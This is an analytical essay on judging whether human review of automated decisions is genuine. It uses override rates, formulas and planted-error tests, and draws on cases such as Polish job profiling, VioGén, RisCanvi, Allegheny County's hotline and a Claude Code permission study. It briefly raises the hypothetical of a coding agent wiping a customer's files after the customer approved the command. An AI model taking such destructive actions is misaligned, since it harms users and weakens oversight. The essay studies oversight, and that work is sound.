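# Override rates and planted errors as evidence that human review is real

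## What it means for a human to review an automated decision

In human review of automated decisions, a person accepts, changes or rejects a computer system's output before it takes effect. The system might score a benefit claim, rank a job applicant, mark a suspicious spot on a scan or propose a command to run on a server. To change or reject the output is to override it. Legislators and companies often propose review as a safeguard against the system's mistakes. Many organisations say they have it, but it is hard to find out whether their reviewers really check the output.

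In 2014, Poland's job centres began using software to sort each unemployed person into one of three profiles, which determined what help that person could apply for. People in the third profile, around 30 per cent of the unemployed, could in practice expect very little. A clerk saw the computed profile and could accept or refuse it. Early statistics indicated that clerks overrode the result in just under 1 case in 100, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, an account of the scheme by the researcher Jedrzej Niklas.

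Staff agreed with 99 of every 100 profiles, which an official could cite as proof that the profiles were good and a critic as proof that nobody was looking at them. Niklas's account is evidence for the critic's reading, since most clerks lacked the time to consider cases in detail and feared trouble from supervisors if someone later questioned a decision. But that evidence concerns the clerks' working conditions, and the override figure adds little to it. The national figure also averages over offices that worked differently. In many areas the computer in effect decided, while in others staff treated the profile as one part of a broader diagnosis.

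Spanish police use a system called VioGén to assess the risk of domestic violence, and external auditors found that officers followed its recommendations in 95 per cent of cases. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a briefing from the European Data Protection Supervisor, says that such high agreement may reflect trust in the tool but also raises doubts about whether the officers exercise any judgement of their own.

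Under the UK's data protection rules, a decision counts as solely automated if no person had a meaningful part in taking it. Organisations that take significant decisions this way face restrictions and must provide safeguards, according to *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?*, guidance on automated decision-making (ADM) from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO). Binns and Gallo wrote for the ICO in *Automated Decision Making* (2019) that a decision stays under the strict rules if a human has merely "rubber-stamped" it. This gives organisations good reason to claim that their reviewers do real work, and the people affected by the decisions good reason to ask for evidence.

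Whether human review is real also affects who is blamed for harm. Green (2022) argued that human oversight policies let vendors and government agencies shirk accountability for the harm their algorithms do. The same problem affects individual users of AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks such as writing and running code. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, observe that the burden of checking agents falls almost entirely on users, who get instructions from the software to "double-check" its work but hardly any means of doing so. If an agent then wipes a customer's files, the firm that built it may answer that the customer approved the command. The strength of that defense depends on whether the customer's review could have led them to reject the command.

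### What the reviewer receives and what the record keeps

Reviewers get very different amounts of information. The Polish clerk received a profile computed from 24 data points, many of which the clerk had entered while interviewing the job seeker. In that interview, the clerk had to match the job seeker's answer about the main obstacle to finding work with one of 22 listed options. Having met the person, the clerk had some chance of noticing a profile that did not fit. A hiring manager may get only a dashboard of scores, as the ICO found when it looked at recruitment software for *Meaningful human involvement*. A programmer supervising a coding agent gets the text of a command and a request for permission to run it.

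The time reviewers have for each decision also varies. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked psychologists and computer scientists to check an AI system's marking of student tests. Each participant had a printed sample solution and 20 minutes to check two exercises with 41 answers each, or a little under 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check every test, and found this ineffective and frustrating.

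Reviewers also differ in what they can do with an output. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for accountability in applications built on language models, defines override authority as the formal right to refuse, modify or replace an output. Some reviewers have all of these options, while others can only accept or refuse the output.

A review usually leaves little record beyond the output, the reviewer's decision and perhaps a time. In *Human review*, part of an audit toolkit, the UK's ICO asks organisations to log each override with the reasons for it, as well as what reviewers considered when they made their final decision. Even a log kept to that standard normally doesn't record whether the output was right.

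### Four possible results

With that entry added, every review falls into one of four groups. The table shows invented figures for each group, based on a system that produces 1,000 outputs, 50 of them wrong.

| | Reviewer approves | Reviewer overrides |
|---|---|---|
| **Output is wrong** | Wrong output passed: 42 | Wrong output caught: 8 |
| **Output is right** | Right output passed: 948 | Right output overridden: 2 |

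Two rates describe the reviewer's performance. The detection rate is the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer overrides, here 8 out of 50, or 16 per cent. The false override rate is the share of right outputs that the reviewer overrides, here 2 out of 950, or about 0.2 per cent. (Researchers who study airport screening call these the hit rate and the false alarm rate.) Each rate comes from one row of the table, so calculating either requires knowing which outputs were right and which were wrong.

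An ordinary log has only the column totals, which in this example are 990 approvals and 10 overrides. The reviewer here missed most of the errors, but another office's log would have the same totals if its system made only 10 mistakes in 1,000 outputs and its reviewer overrode those 10 and nothing else.

Both rates are necessary, because a reviewer can reach a perfect detection rate by rejecting everything. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) warns that a high rate of corrections is not necessarily a sign of good oversight. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) set the most demanding standard for an overseer, which is to step in when the output is wrong and rely on it when it is right.

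The table leaves out three complications. A reviewer may catch a wrong output but replace it with another wrong one. Some decisions have no agreed right answer, so they don't clearly belong in either row. A Polish profile based on a mistyped age was wrong by anyone's standard, but two fair-minded clerks could have disagreed about where to place a person with a chronic illness who was keen to work. A single detection rate can also hide large differences between kinds of output. In its recruitment inquiry, the ICO often saw evidence that hiring managers were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of low-scoring candidates. Such a manager might catch many undeserved high scores but no undeserved low ones.

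### Rubber-stamping and the seeded error

Rubber-stamping means approving outputs without examining them, so that the reviewer would approve them even if they were wrong. Suppose two clerks each approve a correct profile of a job seeker. One has compared it with what the job seeker said in the interview, and the other has clicked only to clear the screen. The outcome is the same, but the second clerk would also have approved the profile if the software had put the job seeker in the wrong group.

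The record of that one case cannot settle the matter, because the reviewer never saw a wrong version of it. Over many cases, an investigator could compare how a reviewer treats wrong and right outputs, but somebody would again have to know which were wrong. Organisations normally learn that from complaints, appeals and accidents, which arrive late and cover only some of the errors. *Just AI Governance* points out that people may fail to object because they do not know the procedure or fear that objecting will count against them. Polish law gave unemployed people no right to challenge their computed profile, though many complained through administrative law anyway.

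Ordinary records settle one extreme case, that of a person who never overrides the machine. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, a paper on AI in software security, argues that such a person is not reviewing if the machine has a measured error rate above zero, "whatever the process document says". To apply this test, someone must have measured the machine's errors separately. The test also does not cover a reviewer who overrides one output in a hundred.

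Testers can check a reviewer against a known right answer by seeding an error. They build a case with a wrong decision, place it among real cases without telling the reviewer which one it is, and see what the reviewer does.

Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, has published both override rates and a planted-error test for human review of the agent's requests for permission. In ordinary use, people approve 97 per cent of these requests. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the company says that most of the requests are probably for safe, routine commands, but it suspects that many users click through by reflex. The approval rate alone does not show which explanation accounts for more of the approvals. The company also hired 1,053 paid testers, who knew only that they were in a coding study, and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly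 dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6 per cent) refused the command and 910 approved it.

That result comes much closer to an answer, but it has limits. The testers worked in an environment set up for the study, where they had no project of their own to lose. Anthropic was arguing for replacing manual approval with an automated check, and the result supported that argument. Each tester encountered only one planted command, so the study can estimate a rate for the group but not reliably for any one person. The result was also published without a false override rate. Ghanem's proposed tests of automated checkers would avoid this last gap by mixing the seeded faults with matched examples that contain none.

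### Authority, attention and ability

A reviewer can let a planted error through because they lack the authority to change the outcome, don't examine the decision, or can't tell a correct decision from an incorrect one. Arguments about human review tend to conflate these reasons, so it helps to consider each separately.

The Polish software let clerks refuse a profile, so they had authority on paper. But the EDPS reports that some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from higher up. *How Context Matters*, a study of the same algorithm, likewise traces the quality of the clerks' oversight to policy, organisation, professional role and technology, whereas earlier research focused on the limits of human cognition. Authority also affects attention, because a clerk who knows that an override will cause trouble has little reason to study the profile.

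Some reviewers have the authority and knowledge to override an automated decision but do not examine it. Between 2016 and 2019, an Australian scheme called Robodebt matched welfare recipients' reported income against tax data and sent debt notices where the two differed. Staff were supposed to validate the notices. According to the EDPS, they had the power and understanding to override them, at least in theory, but management set volume targets and many employees processed the notices without a proper review.

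Other reviewers check the system's answer but cannot tell whether it is right. *A human in the loop is not a control* (Neely, 2026) describes a randomised study in which 48 physicians classified heart sounds with the help of an AI system. The researchers lowered the system's reliability from 90 per cent to 60, then 50, then zero, and the physicians' accuracy fell from about 81 per cent to about 58. The final score suggests that they rejected somewhat more than half of the answers from a system that was by then always wrong, which is better than blind agreement but still a poor safeguard. Only 12.5 per cent volunteered that the system had got worse. Inattention does not explain this well, because one group had to form its own view before seeing the AI's answer, and that group scored 52 per cent in the last stage, against 65 for the others. The study tested a single skill in a laboratory, and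 38 per cent of the participants were still in training.

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation even when available evidence contradicts it. Unlike a rubber-stamper, a reviewer with this bias may examine the evidence and be able to judge it, but still defer to the system. The EDPS cites a 2023 experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, their accuracy dropped significantly, whatever their level of experience, even though they had the images in front of them and the training to read them.

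Philosophers and psychologists have made similar distinctions. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz and colleagues, 2024), as summarised by Faas and colleagues, sets out four requirements that an overseer must meet to be effective: causal power (the means to intervene), epistemic access (enough knowledge to recognise a risk), self-control (which fatigue or drink can take away), and fitting intentions (the motivation to do the job properly). Causal power corresponds to authority and epistemic access to ability, while self-control and fitting intentions bear mostly on whether the person looks.

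An investigator can learn a good deal about reviewers' authority from job descriptions, managers' instructions and interviews with staff. Attention and ability are harder to establish from documents, but a seeded error tests them together. A reviewer who catches the error has both, while a miss does not show which was lacking. The choice of error can help with this. If a professional tester approves a plainly destructive command, lack of attention is the more likely explanation. Ghanem also proposes measuring how many seeded faults reviewers catch unaided. Reviewers who find the errors alone but miss them with the machine's answer on the screen have the ability and are not using it. If reviewers miss the errors either way, more time and sterner reminders will probably not help.

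## What an override rate can and cannot show

Some overrides catch wrong outputs, and others reject right outputs by mistake. An override rate adds the two together. Let R stand for the override rate, e for the system error rate, h for the detection rate and f for the false override rate. Wrong outputs make up a share e of the total and the reviewer overrides a share h of them, which contributes e × h. The other outputs, a share of 1 − e, are right, and the reviewer overrides a share f of those. Together:

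R = e·h + (1 − e)·f

An ordinary log gives only R, and one equation cannot determine three unknowns, so very different combinations of system and reviewer can produce the same rate. *READY or Not* (2026), a framework for deciding whether a company's AI agent is fit to deploy, therefore treats the success rate of human review as something to measure or openly state as an assumption.

### Three reviewers with the same rate

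Suppose three reviewers each handle 10,000 cases. Reviewer A checks a system that is wrong 1 per cent of the time and catches nine errors in ten. Reviewer B checks a system that is wrong 10 per cent of the time and catches fewer than one error in ten. Reviewer C is assigned the same system as B but overrides 1 per cent of the cases at random without looking at them.

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | Reviewer C |
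|---|---|---|---|
| System error rate (e) | 1% | 10% | 10% |
| Detection rate (h) | 90% | 9% | 1% |
| False override rate (f) | 0.1% | 0.1% | 1% |
| Wrong outputs caught | 90 | 90 | 10 |
| Right outputs overridden | 10 | 9 | 90 |
| Override rate (R) | about 1% | about 1% | 1% |
| **Wrong outputs passed** | **10** | **910** | **990** |

All three logs show about 100 overrides, but A passes 10 errors, B passes 910 and C passes 990. C's office would do better with no reviewer. The system alone would make 1,000 wrong decisions there, and C corrects 10 of them but changes 90 correct decisions to wrong ones.

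C's override rate would be 1 per cent with any other system too. A reviewer who picks at random overrides the same share of right and wrong outputs, so h equals f, the error rate drops out of the formula, and R depends only on how often the reviewer chooses to reject.

### Two readings of a low rate

A low override rate can result from good review of a good system. A perfect reviewer overrides every wrong output and no right ones, so the override rate R equals the system's error rate e. If the system is right 99 times in 100, that reviewer approves 99 per cent of its outputs, and any further overrides would be mistakes. The rate should fall as the system improves.

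Another good reason an override rate may fall is that reviewers learn when to trust the system. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) studies the introduction of software that flags blood clots in the lungs on chest scans at an American hospital system. Radiologists rejected 30 per cent of the software's flags in the first year and about 12 per cent by the second. They could often find out later whether a flagged patient had a clot, so they may have learned that the flags deserved more trust than they first gave them. Patient mortality stayed roughly the same, which is mildly reassuring, but mortality is a coarse measure when about nine scans in ten show no clot.

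We would expect the same fall if the radiologists had started checking less carefully. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues name automation bias as a possible explanation but do not choose between the two. They add a third possibility, that hospitals' worries about missed diagnoses and liability push doctors towards agreeing with the software.

Fear of blame can lower the override rate even among reviewers who read every case. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, studied bail judges who received algorithmic recommendations in only some cases. In marginal cases, a lenient recommendation raised lenient decisions by 30 to 40 per cent. Her results are consistent with judges expecting less blame for a mistake if the algorithm made it too. Such a judge may read the file closely and still agree with the recommendation mainly to avoid blame.

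High agreement can also be partly due to chance. The radiologists and the software agreed on 96.7 per cent of scans, but each found a clot in only about one scan in ten. Two readers who picked that many scans at random would agree on about 81 per cent of all scans. Agreement is more informative when split by type of result. The radiologists agreed with 97 per cent of the software's negative results and 84 per cent of its positive ones.

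### Facts that favour one reading

An independent estimate of the system's error rate is most useful when that rate is high. The errors a reviewer catches cannot outnumber the overrides, so the detection rate, h, can be at most R/e. For B and C, whose system is wrong 10 per cent of the time, the maximum is about 10 per cent. Clerks at the Polish job centres overrode 1 per cent of profiles. If 5 per cent of the profiles had been wrong, the clerks could have caught at most a fifth of the errors.

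Ghanem lists the comparison of the override rate with the machine's measured error rate among the indicators of a reviewer's vigilance. The comparison can show that a reviewer is bad, but not that a reviewer is good. Suppose C moved to A's system, which is wrong 1 per cent of the time. C's override rate would then match the error rate exactly, but C would catch only one error in a hundred.

Checking whether the overrides were correct would expose C, since only 10 of C's 100 were. It would not separate A from B, because about 90 per cent of the overrides were correct for both. A and B differ in how many wrong outputs they approved. If an auditor rechecked 100 of B's approvals at random, about nine would be wrong, while 100 of A's would probably contain no errors. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends auditing a sample of agreements for this purpose, and making reviewers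 give reasons when they agree as well as when they disagree.

Finding out who was right can be difficult, though. In the radiology study, only 3.8 per cent of patients had a second scan within 30 days, and they were not a random sample. Where the radiologist had first diagnosed a clot and the software had not, both found no clot on 54 per cent of the later scans. The radiologist may have been wrong the first time, or treatment may have cleared the clot.

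A change in the system's quality offers another kind of evidence. By the formula, each extra percentage point of system errors raises the override rate by h − f points if the reviewer keeps working as before. If the error rate rose by four points for all three reviewers, A's override rate would rise from 1 per cent to 4.6 per cent, B's would rise to about 1.3 per cent, and C's would stay the same.

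A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, created something close to this experiment. Workers on the county's child welfare hotline decide which reports of neglect or abuse to investigate, using a risk score from 1 to 20. Above a certain predicted risk, the software labels a case for mandatory investigation, and a worker needs a supervisor's approval to close it. For a time, some database queries wrongly returned zeros, so workers saw incorrect scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, later recalculated the scores and compared the workers' decisions with both the scores workers had seen and the corrected ones.

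Workers declined to investigate 34 per cent of all cases that carried the mandatory label. They declined 43 per cent of the cases labelled by mistake, even though each refusal required a supervisor's consent. They did better at spotting risk that the software had understated. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, workers investigated nearly 60 per cent of those that should have scored higher, compared with about 30 per cent of the rest. The visits that followed supported their decisions. Social workers offered services in more than half of the investigated cases with understated scores, and in 15 per cent of the other investigated cases.

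This is good evidence that the workers were exercising judgement. They were not simply ignoring the tool, since their decisions followed the risk scores more closely after it was introduced. But they investigated 57 per cent of the cases with a mistaken mandatory label. Some of those investigations may have been justified, because a label counted as mistaken if it did not match the model's own corrected calculation, and the phone call could have given good grounds for a visit anyway. Conditions were also favourable, since workers could look up the underlying records and had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed.

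An override rate that moves with the system's errors is therefore a good sign, but its size needs careful interpretation because people may change how they work when a system gets worse. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* found that recruiters with a lower-quality AI learned to work with it better and improved their performance. The more experienced recruiters accounted for most of this effect. A detection rate measured with a poor system may not hold for a good one.

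### Comparing reviewers on randomly assigned cases

If an organisation assigns cases at random, each reviewer faces about the same share of wrong outputs, so large differences in their override rates must come from the reviewers. If one clerk overrides 1 per cent of cases and another overrides 6 per cent, at least one of them is making mistakes, because two perfect reviewers would both match the system's error rate. The rates alone do not show which clerk is worse. Rates based on few overrides are also unreliable, because a clerk with a true rate of 1 per cent could easily record anywhere from two to nine overrides in 500 cases by luck.

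Equal rates are no more conclusive. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues measured how often radiologists moved the cursor over the image behind a positive alert. The least engaged group did so for 8 per cent of alerts and the most engaged for 45 per cent, yet both agreed with 81 per cent of the software's positive results. The researchers suggest that the first group was bypassing the software and the second was examining its findings. (The first group may still have studied the scans carefully, since the cursor records attention to the software and not to the patient's images.)

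*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) measured whether overrides improved decisions, not only how often they occurred. It covered 62 bail judges and 37,855 cases in a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States. An algorithm recommended release or detention before trial, and the judge could override it. By law, the judges were supposed to consider only the risk that a defendant would miss court or be arrested again. The assignment of judges depended largely on the time of arrest, so it was close to random among cases from the same shift.

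For each judge, the researchers calculated how many released defendants later missed court or were arrested. They compared this with an estimate of how many would have done so if the algorithm had released the same share of defendants. Holding the share fixed matters because a judge may override the algorithm simply to release more people, without being any worse at telling who is dangerous.

Nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released, but the researchers could estimate misconduct by comparing judges. Some judges release almost everyone below a given risk score, and because cases are assigned randomly, their defendants are on average like those of stricter judges. The researchers plotted misconduct against release rates across judges and extended the line to the point where a judge would release everybody. This gave them an estimated misconduct rate for the whole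 group, including the people whom stricter judges had kept in jail.

The researchers estimated that 10 per cent of the judges did better than the algorithm and 90 per cent did worse, with 69 per cent doing worse than if they had released the same number of defendants at random. The better and worse judges overrode the algorithm at similar rates, so a court administrator could not have told them apart from a list of override rates. Even with all this data, most of the estimates for individual judges were too imprecise to identify the good ones. The results assume that judges were pursuing the goal the law gave them, but the results changed little when the researchers gave more weight to serious offences or looked at different groups of defendants separately.

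### High rates and minimum quotas

These judges overrode 18 per cent of recommendations, including 54 per cent of those to detain, so they were not rubber-stamping. Even so, about 15.9 per cent of the defendants they released missed court or were arrested again, compared with an estimated 14.7 per cent if they had released everyone. Angelova and colleagues also cite a 2018 study by Hoffman, Kahn and Li, in which hiring managers who often overrode a screening tool hired worse recruits.

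Frequent overrides are not necessarily harmful. *Better Together?* (2025), a randomised trial in child protection, found that an algorithm can improve workers' decisions even when they do not follow its predictions by rote. But when the override rate exceeds the system's error rate, the reviewer must have rejected at least enough correct outputs to account for the difference. A reviewer who overrides 20 per cent of the outputs of a system that is wrong 1 per cent of the time has rejected at least 19 correct outputs for every 100 reviewed.

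Requiring a minimum number of overrides might seem a good way to prevent rubber-stamping. American prisons, which have a similar norm, use scoring forms to decide how closely to guard each prisoner, and staff can override the result. *Objective Prison Classification* (Hardyman and Austin, 2021), a guide published by the US National Institute of Corrections, gives a general standard of 5 to 15 per cent for discretionary overrides, with about half raising the security level and half lowering it. It warns that staff who rarely override may not be using their professional judgement.

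The norm has sensible reasons behind it. No form can cover everything about a prisoner, so some scores will need adjusting, and staff who know that managers expect overrides have less reason to fear making one. The Polish clerks, who worried about trouble from their supervisors, might have welcomed that. But a norm that prompts managers to look into an unusual rate is very different from a quota that each reviewer must meet.

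Suppose a system is wrong in 1 per cent of 10,000 cases and its reviewers must override at least 5 per cent. A reviewer can meet this quota without reading the cases, by overriding 500 at random. On average this catches 5 of the 100 errors and reverses 495 correct outputs. With the 95 errors missed, that makes 590 wrong decisions, compared with 100 from the system alone. The reviewer could also meet the prison guide's even split between higher and lower levels by tossing a coin to choose the direction of each override.

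A conscientious reviewer who finds all 100 errors must still reverse 400 correct outputs to meet the quota. Setting the quota below the system's error rate would avoid forcing these mistakes, but that requires knowing the error rate, and a careless reviewer could still meet the quota by overriding outputs at random. The quota would also spoil the override rate as evidence, because a rate of 5 per cent would then show mainly that reviewers knew the rule.

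### What the count leaves out

All of this assumes that the log records every override correctly, which is often untrue. In many systems, a reviewer can change part of an output, so someone has to decide how large a change counts as an override. Angelova and colleagues sorted bail decisions into release and detention. If the algorithm recommended release and the judge set money bail, the case counted as agreement when the defendant paid and as an override when the defendant could not, even though the judge's decision could be identical. This could affect many cases, since more than a third of released defendants had money bail as a condition.

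Reviewers can also intervene without changing the output directly. Faas and colleagues list changing a system's inputs and passing the intervention to somebody else as tasks of human oversight. A clerk who notices a mistyped age and runs the profile again has caught an error, but the log may show only that the clerk approved the second profile. Similarly, when a programmer rejects a coding agent's plan in conversation and later approves the improved command, the log may show only the approval.

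Escalation can also hide disagreement with the software. If an Allegheny worker wanted to close a case with a mandatory label and the supervisor refused, a log of final decisions would record agreement with the software. In the bail system, pretrial officers reviewed the algorithm's recommendation before the judge did and proposed overriding it in about 8 per cent of cases, nearly always in favour of detention. An override rate based only on the judges' decisions does not show this earlier review.

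The log should also preserve the output exactly as the reviewer saw it. In Allegheny, information about a family could change after the decision, so a score recalculated later might differ from the one on the worker's screen even without a software fault. An auditor who relied on recalculated scores could therefore misidentify which decisions were overrides.

The override rate also depends on which cases are counted. De-Arteaga and colleagues excluded 19 per cent of hotline referrals because the law required an investigation whatever the worker thought, and then 19 per cent of the remainder because the family already had an open investigation. Including such cases, in which the worker has no decision to make, would lower the override rate even if workers reviewed the rest just as carefully.

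## Override rates, review times and appeal reversals in real systems

Published override rates rarely come with the details needed to interpret them, such as which cases they cover or who counted. Two examples are VioGén, the Spanish police tool for domestic violence, and RisCanvi, which prisons in Catalonia use to estimate how likely a prisoner is to reoffend. The figure usually given for both is that staff leave about 95 per cent of results unchanged.

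### VioGén and a figure from 2014

Eticas' *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022) takes the 95 per cent figure from a 2014 study by Zurita Bayona. The auditors had no access to the system's data, and they describe the figure both as the share of scores that stayed the same and as the share of officers who chose not to change them. If 95 per cent of scores stay the same, every officer might be changing one score in 20, or one officer in 20 might be changing every score while the rest change none. In the first case all the officers may be using some judgement, but in the second most women get no second opinion.

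Ten years after that study, Spanish officials still gave a figure of about 95 per cent, according to The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024), a reprinted New York Times report. It is unclear whether that figure came from a new count.

The changes may also go mostly one way. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* describes officers raising a score by hand when they see a higher risk, but doesn't mention any power to lower one. If officers can only raise scores, the override rate should leave out women already at the top level, because their scores can't go any higher.

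Spain's interior ministry says that about 8 per cent of women whom VioGén rated at "negligible" risk and 14 per cent of those rated at "low" risk reported further harm. In a judicial review of 98 killings, the Times found that the system had scored 55 of the victims as negligible or low risk. These figures make it hard to defend accepting low scores without question, but they do not show what share of scores an attentive officer should have changed. A woman can be attacked even if her low score was correct, and some of these attacks may have had no warning signs when she made her complaint. Women with high scores also get more protection, which may prevent attacks and make correct scores look too high. To find the errors that officers could have caught, somebody would have to reassess the original files without knowing what happened next.

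According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, the ministry called the Eticas audit unrigorous because it rested on 31 interviews, compared with more than five million risk assessments since 2007. That is a fair objection to general conclusions drawn from the interviews, but it does not affect the 95 per cent figure, which came from another source and which officials have since repeated.

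### RisCanvi and the prisoners it missed

Jordi Camps, an official in the Catalan justice department, said in an interview that the staff who validate RisCanvi's results agree with the algorithm "in 95% of cases, if not more", according to AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled*. About 750 people worked with the tool, 100 of them as validators. Psychologists, social workers and others enter up to 43 risk factors for each prisoner, the software calculates a low, medium or high risk, and a validator decides whether that level fits the information. A later audit, Eticas' *Automating (In)Justice*, likewise reports changes in fewer than 5 per cent of cases.

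Unlike VioGén, RisCanvi has a published error rate to compare with this figure. Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, checked its forecasts for 1,881 people released in 2019. Within five years, 29 per cent had gone back to prison for a new crime. RisCanvi had failed to flag 84 per cent of these people and had wrongly flagged 5 per cent of the others. Overall, it was wrong about 28 per cent of the time, roughly the same error rate as predicting that nobody would reoffend.

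If validators changed 5 per cent of results and every change was right, they could have corrected at most about 18 per cent of these errors. This comparison is rough because the two figures come from different periods and RisCanvi also forecasts other things, such as self-harm. The Catalan authorities therefore cannot argue that human review corrects most of the tool's mistakes.

That does not mean the validators were careless. In reviewing earlier research, De-Arteaga and colleagues distinguish diagnosis, where a right answer exists at the time, from forecasting, where even the best judge will sometimes be wrong. A validator who read every page of a prisoner's file could not have known what that person would do four years later. Validators could also have noticed when a colleague entered the wrong drug history, but the forecasting results do not show how often they did.

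The high agreement is also less impressive than it looks, because RisCanvi flagged only about 8 per cent of the people in Singh and Castillo's sample. Someone who marked every prisoner as unlikely to reoffend, without seeing a file or a score, would have agreed with it about 92 per cent of the time.

The problem is worse for rarer events. Dribia Data Research's *Informe Tiresias* (2024), an audit of RisCanvi, found that the tool's short screening version did not rate as high risk any prisoner who later broke the terms of their sentence, for example by not returning from leave. Such breaches followed about 0.6 per cent of assessments. A validator who approved every low result would have been right about 99 times in 100 but missed every breach.

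The 95 per cent figure also leaves out prisoners who had no current result to review. Of the 7,302 prisoners involved in violent incidents between 2017 and 2022, 79 per cent had no valid risk assessment at the time, according to Ara's *A study warns that 80% of prisoners involved in violent incidents had* (2025). Either staff had not done an assessment or the last one had passed its six-month limit.

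The Catalan government planned to update the algorithm in 2025. In June 2026, Singh and Castillo still described the existing version as in use, and proposed simpler replacements that missed far fewer reoffenders.

Martínez Cristóbal argues that automation bias and institutional pressure to be cautious have led the staff who use both Spanish systems to set their own judgement aside. The agreement rates are consistent with this but do not prove it.

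### Polish clerks who disliked the tool they followed

The Polish case gives better reason to doubt that agreement meant approval. Clerks changed fewer than 1 in 100 of the computed profiles, yet 44 per cent of local job centres told the government that profiling was useless in their daily work, and 80 per cent wanted the system changed, as AlgorithmWatch reported. Still, a job centre may find a tool useless because it adds nothing to what clerks already know, rather than because its profiles are wrong.

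The clerks are unlikely to have reached the same answers as the software independently, because people were spread across three profiles. According to HIIG, a German research institute, the software placed 2 per cent of people in the first profile, 65 per cent in the second and 33 per cent in the third. A clerk who put everyone in the second profile would have agreed with the software only 65 per cent of the time. To agree 99 per cent of the time, clerks had to either follow the software's profile or assess people's job prospects on their own and get almost exactly the same results.

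Nobody has published an error rate for the profiles, so it is not known how many the clerks should have changed. In their study of the Polish algorithm, *Czy algorytmy wprowadzają w błąd?*, Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska point out that because access to such systems is restricted, it is often unknown whether the underlying models were applied correctly or used reliable data. Poland's Supreme Audit Office found the scheme ineffective and potentially discriminatory, partly because its scoring rules treated women and men differently. The scheme ended in 2019 after a human rights challenge, according to GISWatch.

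### Frequent overrides in Allegheny County

Workers on Allegheny County's child welfare hotline overrode their software much more often, closing 34 per cent of the cases that it labelled for mandatory investigation. Many of those decisions may have been right even where the score was accurate. The software predicted whether a child would later enter foster care or be the subject of another call, but workers also had to consider what the caller had said, whether somebody had recently investigated the family and how many investigations the county could afford.

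Limited resources could explain some of the overrides. Workers investigated about 45 per cent of all cases both before and after the county adopted the tool, probably because the county could not handle more. If the software labels more cases than investigators have time for, workers have to close some of them, however good the labels are.

Staff also needed a supervisor's approval to close a labelled case, so they had to justify rejecting the label but not following it. Before the tool was introduced, they investigated 58 per cent of the cases that would have qualified for the label. Afterwards, they investigated 71 per cent. Because the scores and the approval rule were introduced together, the effect of better information can't be separated from the effect of staff not wanting to ask a supervisor for approval.

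A rule of this kind makes a high override rate stronger evidence of real review, because each refusal took workers some effort. It also makes a low rate harder to interpret, since workers might notice a bad recommendation but decide that challenging it is not worth the effort.

The software fault helps with these difficulties because it shows how workers decided when the score on the screen was wrong. When a case should have carried the mandatory label, workers investigated at about the same rate whatever score they saw, even when the displayed foster care score was more than 12 points too low on the 20-point scale. They had evidently learned of the danger from the call or the county's records.

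This is hard to reconcile with the rise from 58 to 71 per cent, because a score that does not affect workers' decisions should not change how many cases they investigate. Very large errors were rare, so the rates for those cases are imprecise. The tool may also have encouraged workers to search the records more thoroughly in general, but the study does not resolve the discrepancy.

Outside the top group of scores, workers investigated cases with overstated scores about as often as correctly scored ones. This may be because an overstated score left no obvious clue, whereas a worker who opened the records could see a family history that the software had counted as zero. The approval rule cannot explain the pattern, since it applied only to the top group.

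Decisions improved a little overall. Social workers opened a new case for the family after 18 per cent of investigations before the tool was introduced and 21 per cent afterwards, though other changes at the county could have contributed to the rise.

The software showed workers a score but no reasons for it. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that a list of the inputs might have helped workers spot the fault, or might have looked so complete that they stopped opening the original records. They also ask whether staff who were hired after the tool arrived, and who never learned to make these decisions without it, would do as well.

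That question has become more pressing, because the study covers only August 2016 to December 2017. The county replaced the first version of the tool in December 2018 with one that used a new algorithm, data sources and policies, according to Allegheny County's *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (2019). The county's web page *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* describes the tool as still in use. The good result from 2017 is therefore weak evidence about the people who answer the phones now. Repeating the study deliberately would also be difficult. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that a randomised trial, which would mean showing workers false scores about real children, would be unethical.

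### Job applicants whom managers barely considered

An overall override rate can look acceptable even if reviewers ignore a large group of people. In 2026, the UK's ICO reported that most employers it spoke to believed their recruitment software only supported decisions, because a hiring manager made the final choice. But the evidence it saw suggested that decisions were solely automated in practice.

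The ICO gives the example of a manager whose software marks each candidate green, amber or red. The manager has been trained to review every score and has access to every candidate's answers, but concentrates on the greens, looks at some of the ambers and only glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO treats these rejections as solely automated, although a person clicked the button. A successful applicant for the same job may have had a careful human review.

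Suppose such a manager receives 20 green, 20 amber and 60 red candidates, reads the green applications closely, turns down ten of them and otherwise follows the software. The override rate is 50 per cent for the greens and zero for the reds, but the overall rate of 10 per cent hides this difference and looks like independent judgement. Separate rates for each colour would reveal it. A zero rate for the reds would not prove neglect, since all 60 might have been unsuitable, but it would be a reason to check whether the manager had read any of them. If the software records which applications a manager opened, that log could settle the question.

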